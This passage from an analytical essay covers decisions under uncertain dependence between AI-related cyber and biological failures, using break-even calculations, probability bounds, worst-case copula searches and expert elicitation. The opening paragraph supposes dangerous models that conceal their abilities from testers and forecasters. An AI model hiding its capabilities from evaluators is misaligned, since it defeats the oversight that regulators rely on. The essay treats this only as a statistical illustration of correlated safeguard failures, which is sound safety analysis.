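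Such a forecaster could catch dangers that testers miss, but both may also miss the same ones. Suppose half of all dangerous models show their abilities openly and the other half conceal them. The forecaster and the testers each miss 10% of the open ones and 80% of the concealed ones, so each misses 45% overall. If their failures were independent across all dangerous models, both would miss about 20% of them. If their failures are independent only within each group, both miss 32.5%, and the probability that the testers miss a danger the forecaster has missed is 0.72 instead of 0.45. Past cases would not reveal this dependence if regulators had learned only of the open models, because each safeguard would appear to miss 10% of dangers and both together only 1%.

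## How accurate a dependence estimate must be to change a decision

The difference between 0.45 and 0.72 matters only if it would change someone's decision. A regulator who would hire more testers in either case doesn't need to know which is right. An estimate of dependence only needs to be accurate enough to rank the options, so the required accuracy depends on what they are.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally priced programs. All figures here are invented for illustration. A bad cyber failure alone causes 1 unit of loss, a bad biological failure alone causes 1, and both together cause 10.

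- The **tailored** program strengthens cyber defenses. It cuts P(A) from 0.10 to 0.04 and leaves P(B) and P(B given A) unchanged.
- The **broad** program pays for emergency capacity, such as hospitals that can run without their networks. Both failures stay as likely as before, but the two together cost 2 instead of 10.

Write c for P(B given A). Under the tailored program, each failure costs 1, and a double failure adds another 8:

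expected loss = 0.04 + 0.05 + 8 × 0.04c = 0.09 + 0.32c

Under the broad program, a double failure causes no more loss than two separate failures, so the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 whatever c is. The two programs have the same expected loss when c is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19.

| Where c comes from | c | Loss, tailored | Loss, broad | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.15 | Tailored |
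| Common-driver network | 0.16 | 0.142 | 0.15 | Tailored |
| Intermediate case | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.15 | Broad |
| Expert's direct answer | 0.30 | 0.186 | 0.15 | Broad |
| Strongest dependence | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.15 | Broad |

An error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the other side of 0.19 from the true value. If the true value is 0.30, an expert who says 0.22 leads the government to the right program, and an expert who says 0.15 leads it to the wrong one. The rainfall specialists made an error of that size, and the typical laboratory error is also large enough to move the estimate below 0.19.

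Mistakes close to the break-even point matter little. Choosing the wrong program causes a loss of 0.32 times the distance between c and the break-even value of 0.1875. Buying the tailored program therefore loses only 0.004 if c is really 0.20, but 0.10 if c is 0.50.

The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. If the loss from both failures together is 5, the programs tie at 0.50, the highest possible value of c, so the tailored program is never worse. If that loss is 32, the broad program is at least as good even under independence. The break-even point falls to 0.125 if the tailored program cuts P(A) only to 0.05, or if attackers who meet stronger cyber defenses switch to biology and raise P(B) to 0.07. If cyber failures cause some of the biological ones, preventing A also prevents some of B, and the break-even point rises to about 0.22. Estimating the loss from a double failure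 may therefore matter more than refining the estimate of c.

### Ranking the options with bounds

The simplest method that needs no estimate of c uses the bounds that probability theory sets on it. With the agreed marginals, c can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, so the tailored program's expected loss is between 0.09 and 0.25. The broad program's expected loss of 0.15 lies inside that range, so the bounds alone can't rank the two programs.

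Other options can be ranked without estimating dependence. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.8c, and the tailored program reduces that loss by 0.06 + 0.48c, which is at least 0.06. A government choosing between the two should therefore buy the program at any price below 0.06.

Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, lists three rules for choosing when each option has a range of expected outcomes:

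- **Interval dominance** prefers an option only if its worst case beats the other's best case. It can't separate the tailored program (0.09 to 0.25) from doing nothing (0.15 to 0.55), because the ranges overlap.
- **Maximality** compares the options at the same value of c and drops any option that another beats at every value. This drops doing nothing but keeps both programs.
- **The worst-case rule** picks the option with the best worst case, which is the broad program.

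Knowing only that the dependence is not negative narrows the range, as Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) show in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. Here it raises the minimum c from 0 to 0.05 and the tailored program's minimum loss to 0.106. That doesn't settle the decision, because the break-even point is still higher.

Knowing what links the events helps more. Chen, Furman and Lin (2025), in *Marginal expected shortfall*, calculate the range of one company's possible average losses when the whole market is having its worst losses. The range narrows if the companies share a common background factor. Likewise, if a driver D with probability 0.2 is the only link between A and B and makes both more likely, c can't exceed 0.25, so the tailored program's loss is at most 0.17. Either program could still be better, but the most the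 government can lose by choosing the tailored one falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

An expert's stated range of correlations can be too wide to be useful. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives thresholds that an assumed range must pass to improve on the limits set by the marginals. For A and B those limits are −0.08 and 0.69, so an expert who is sure that the correlation lies between −0.2 and 0.8 has added no information. The programs tie at a correlation of 0.21, so a range ranks them only if it lies entirely above or entirely below that value.

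For quantities such as the damages X and Y, even knowing the correlation exactly may not help. Ferson and colleagues took two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and calculated bounds on the distribution of their sum. In the tails, the bounds were no narrower when they set the correlation to zero than when they assumed nothing about the dependence, and setting the correlation to 0.5 hardly narrowed them.

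An analyst can also start from a best estimate and ask how wrong it could be. *Robust risk evaluation of joint life insurance under dependence uncertainty* (2025) calculates bounds over every copula within a chosen distance of a reference copula. In the worked example, the network's joint probability is 0.01625 and the ranking changes at 0.01875, so raising the estimate by about 15% would reverse the ranking. The expert's direct answer of 0.30 leaves more room for error, because it would have to be too high by more than 0.11 to give the wrong ranking.

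### Probability bounds analysis

Probability bounds analysis handles uncertainty about the marginals together with uncertainty about their dependence. An analyst who can't justify a single distribution for a quantity gives two cumulative curves that enclose the true one. This pair is called a probability box, or p-box. A minimum and a maximum alone give a wide box, and each further fact, such as a median, narrows it. For a yes-or-no event, the box is a range for its probability.

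Ferson and colleagues give an example with two rare events, one with a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and the other between 0.00025 and 0.00035. Under independence, the chance of both is at most about 0.0000009. With no assumption about dependence, it is at most 0.00035, 400 times as high. The chance of at least one is at most 0.00285 in both cases. Dependence therefore matters much more when a loss requires both failures than when either one is enough to cause it.

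Iskandar notes that many uses of the method assume independent inputs and extends it to inputs that may depend on one another. The calculation has three steps:

1. Cut the probability scale of each input into slices. Each slice corresponds to a range of values for that input.
2. Combine the slices of all the inputs into cells, and find the smallest and largest loss in each cell.
3. Give each cell a probability. Under independence, this is the product of the slices' probabilities, and a copula gives a different figure. If the dependence is unknown, a linear program searches every assignment that keeps the marginals fixed and finds the highest and lowest chance of a large loss.

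Iskandar's example is a border inspection that tests ten animals from an imported herd. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak are described by p-boxes, and the test's accuracy by precise distributions. If all the inputs are independent, the chance of a loss above 3 million is between 0 and 0.477. The upper bound rises to 0.502 if the dependence between infection rate and outbreak cost is left open. It rises to 0.525 if those two are instead kept independent of each other but may each depend on the test's accuracy in any way.

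Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the results, but most of the width of their range was there before dependence was varied, because the infection rate alone could vary 16-fold. Some of the smaller differences also look like numerical error, because leaving two dependences unspecified gave a slightly narrower range than leaving only one of them unspecified, which is impossible in an exact calculation. The example covers only one option, testing ten animals, so it doesn't show whether dependence would change the decision about how many animals to test.

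The worked example is more sensitive to dependence because its largest loss arises only when both failures happen. But if the marginal probabilities for AI threats are as uncertain as the infection rate, better estimates of dependence alone won't be enough to make the decision.

### Searching for the worst dependence

The worst case is easy to find for two events, but with many inputs and a complicated loss, an analyst has to search for it. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes this calculation as difficult even when the marginals are known exactly. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) proves that the search can stay within one class of distributions without missing the worst case, provided the loss never falls when an input rises and the analyst cares only about the tail.

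*Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues, 2018) applies a practical search for harmful dependence to an industrial component that had never failed. A computer model calculates the ratio of the component's strength to the stress on it during an accident, and the ratio should stay above 1. The model has six uncertain inputs, which form 15 pairs, and the researchers knew the dependence for only two. They started with the other 13 pairs independent, tried different strengths of dependence for each, kept the pair that did the most harm, and repeated the process.

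With the 13 pairs independent, the ratio was above about 1.8 in 99% of simulated accidents. The worst dependence the researchers found lowered this figure to about 1.1, and it took only four additional pairs. The component still passes, but by a much smaller margin. Experts gave only a plausible range for each pair rather than a point estimate. However, the researchers used only Gaussian copulas for the component, which have no tail dependence, so the true worst case could be below 1.1.

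The worst case can also occur at partial rather than perfect dependence. In one of the researchers' test problems, with two heavy-tailed quantities, the median result was worst at a Kendall's correlation of about 0.53. Ferson and Hajagos (2006), in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, add that varying a correlation from −1 to 1 still misses some possible results, because the dependence may not follow a simple pattern.

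In the worked example, the worst case is that the two failures coincide as often as possible if a double failure costs 10, but that they never coincide if it costs 1.5, perhaps because one emergency response serves both. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) measures how much dependence matters with the "correlation gap", the expected cost under the worst dependence divided by the expected cost under independence. For a government that does nothing, the gap is 0.55/0.19, or 2.9, when a double failure costs 10, and only 1.02 when it costs 1.5.

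Agrawal and colleagues prove that the gap is at most about 1.58 if each failure adds no more cost than it would have added after fewer failures. If later failures add more, the gap can be very large. For example, suppose ten customers each have an even chance of needing one unit of capacity. Buying nine units in advance costs 9, buying ten costs 12, and buying a unit late costs 1,024. If the customers' needs are independent, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten need a unit, so buying nine has an expected cost of 10 and looks best. If the customers all need capacity together or not at all, buying nine has an expected cost of 521.

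### Asking experts which side of the line they are on

An analyst who knows the break-even point can ask experts, "If cyber defenses fail badly, is the chance that biological defenses also fail badly in the same five years above or below 19%?" The expert doesn't have to choose between 0.25 and 0.40, since both lead to the broad program. The analyst can catch experts who read the condition backwards by also asking whether P(A given B) is above or below 37.5%, which is the same threshold expressed as the reverse conditional.

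The decision threshold can also be expressed as a probability conditional on the common cause, D. In the common-driver network, with the marginals and the other judgments fixed, c passes 0.19 when P(B given D) passes 0.23. P(B given D) is the probability of a bad biological failure if highly capable AI without working safeguards is widely available. The expert put it at 0.20, only 0.03 below the threshold.

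Counting the experts on each side of the threshold can mislead. Suppose six experts think c is 0.15 and four think it is 0.40. The majority is below the threshold, but the average is 0.25, and the average determines the expected loss because the loss rises linearly with c. The analyst therefore also has to ask how far above or below the threshold each expert thinks c is. Asking about the threshold gives experts a number they may stick to, so it is safer to get their own estimates first and not to tell them which program each answer favors.

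### A rough number or none

One side of a long dispute holds that a rough elicited number is better than a tacit assumption of independence. Its best argument is that nobody can avoid assuming some number. A government that minimizes expected loss and buys the tailored program is assuming that c averages less than 0.19, even if no one wrote c down. Leaving dependence out of the model sets c to 0.05, a value no one in the worked example believes. Iskandar likewise treats independence as a substantive assumption that needs a defense. Ferson and colleagues say that missing evidence doesn't justify it and that analysts should model dependence "if only approximately".

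An expert's estimate of the dependence may be poor, since no one has measured the accuracy of such judgments about disasters that have never happened. Ferson and colleagues recommend using bounds instead of a guess when the dependence is unknown.

The other side holds that numbers without a track record mislead, and that robust or qualitative methods serve better. In the worked example, the same expert reached 0.16 through the network and 0.30 when asked directly, and the two values favor different programs. The choice of program would then have depended on how the question was asked, and the official reading the result would have seen only a figure. Rüschendorf (2016), in *Risk bounds and partial dependence information*, calls this kind of danger, from precise but possibly wrong models, "model risk". Attackers who respond to defenses make this risk worse, as Brown and Cox argued about terrorism.

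Robust analysis also encourages people to look for better options. Suppose that splitting the money cuts P(A) to 0.07 and the cost of a double failure to 4. The expected loss is then 0.12 + 0.14c. The broad program can be 0.06 worse than the tailored one, and the tailored one can be 0.10 worse than the broad one, but the split is never more than 0.04 worse than the better of the two. A government could therefore choose the split without settling the value of c.

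Robust methods also require judgment, because someone has to choose the range and the decision rule. Suppose the experts agree only that c is between 0.05 and 0.30. The worst-case rule picks the broad program, whose largest loss is 0.15, over the tailored one, whose largest loss is 0.186. A rule that minimizes the largest possible regret, meaning the extra loss from not having chosen the better program, picks the tailored one. Its largest regret is 0.036, compared with 0.044 for the broad program. Over the full range from 0 to 0.50, both rules pick the broad program, even if every expert thinks c is below 0.10. The marginals of 0.10 and 0.05 are also not based on any record, but these calculations treat them as exact.

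Qualitative methods avoid false precision but don't always provide enough information to make a decision. A cross-impact balance, for example, doesn't measure how strong the dependence is, but it can help identify a shared cause and, from that, another option.

The two positions disagree only when the plausible range of dependence crosses the break-even point. If it doesn't, the range is enough to make the decision. If it does, an analyst who refuses to give a single number still has to make a judgment when choosing a decision rule.

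### When the bounds are too wide

Rüschendorf warns that bounds based on the marginals alone may be too wide to use in practice. For joint failures, the upper bound grows relative to the probability under independence as the events get rarer. The highest possible joint probability of two events is their joint probability under independence divided by the larger marginal. That is 10 times the independent value for A and B, and 100 times for two events that each have probability 0.01. If three safeguards each fail with probability 0.05, the probability that all three fail can be anywhere from zero to 400 times the independent value.

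Extra information narrows some bounds much more than others. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) reports that it typically narrows bounds on large losses significantly. *Improved Robust Price Bounds for Multi-Asset Derivatives under Market-Implied Dependence Information* (2022) gives a pricing example with four financial contracts. Assuming that a correlation is at least 0.75 cuts the upper limit for one contract from 31.6 to 2.2 but leaves the upper limits for two others unchanged. Before asking experts for a fact, an analyst should therefore check whether it could move the bounds past the break-even point.

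When the bounds fall on both sides of the line, an elicitation has to be only moderately accurate to be worth having. Suppose the analyst thinks c is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.30. The average is 0.175, so the government buys the tailored program and expects to lose 0.146. If it could learn the true value before choosing, it would expect to lose 0.128, which is 0.018 less. If a single failure costs $10 billion, that reduction is worth $180 million.

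A panel that picked the right value 70% of the time would be worth a third of that, $60 million, far more than it would cost to run. A panel that was right less than 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it answered 0.30, the average would stay below 0.19 and the government should still buy the tailored program.
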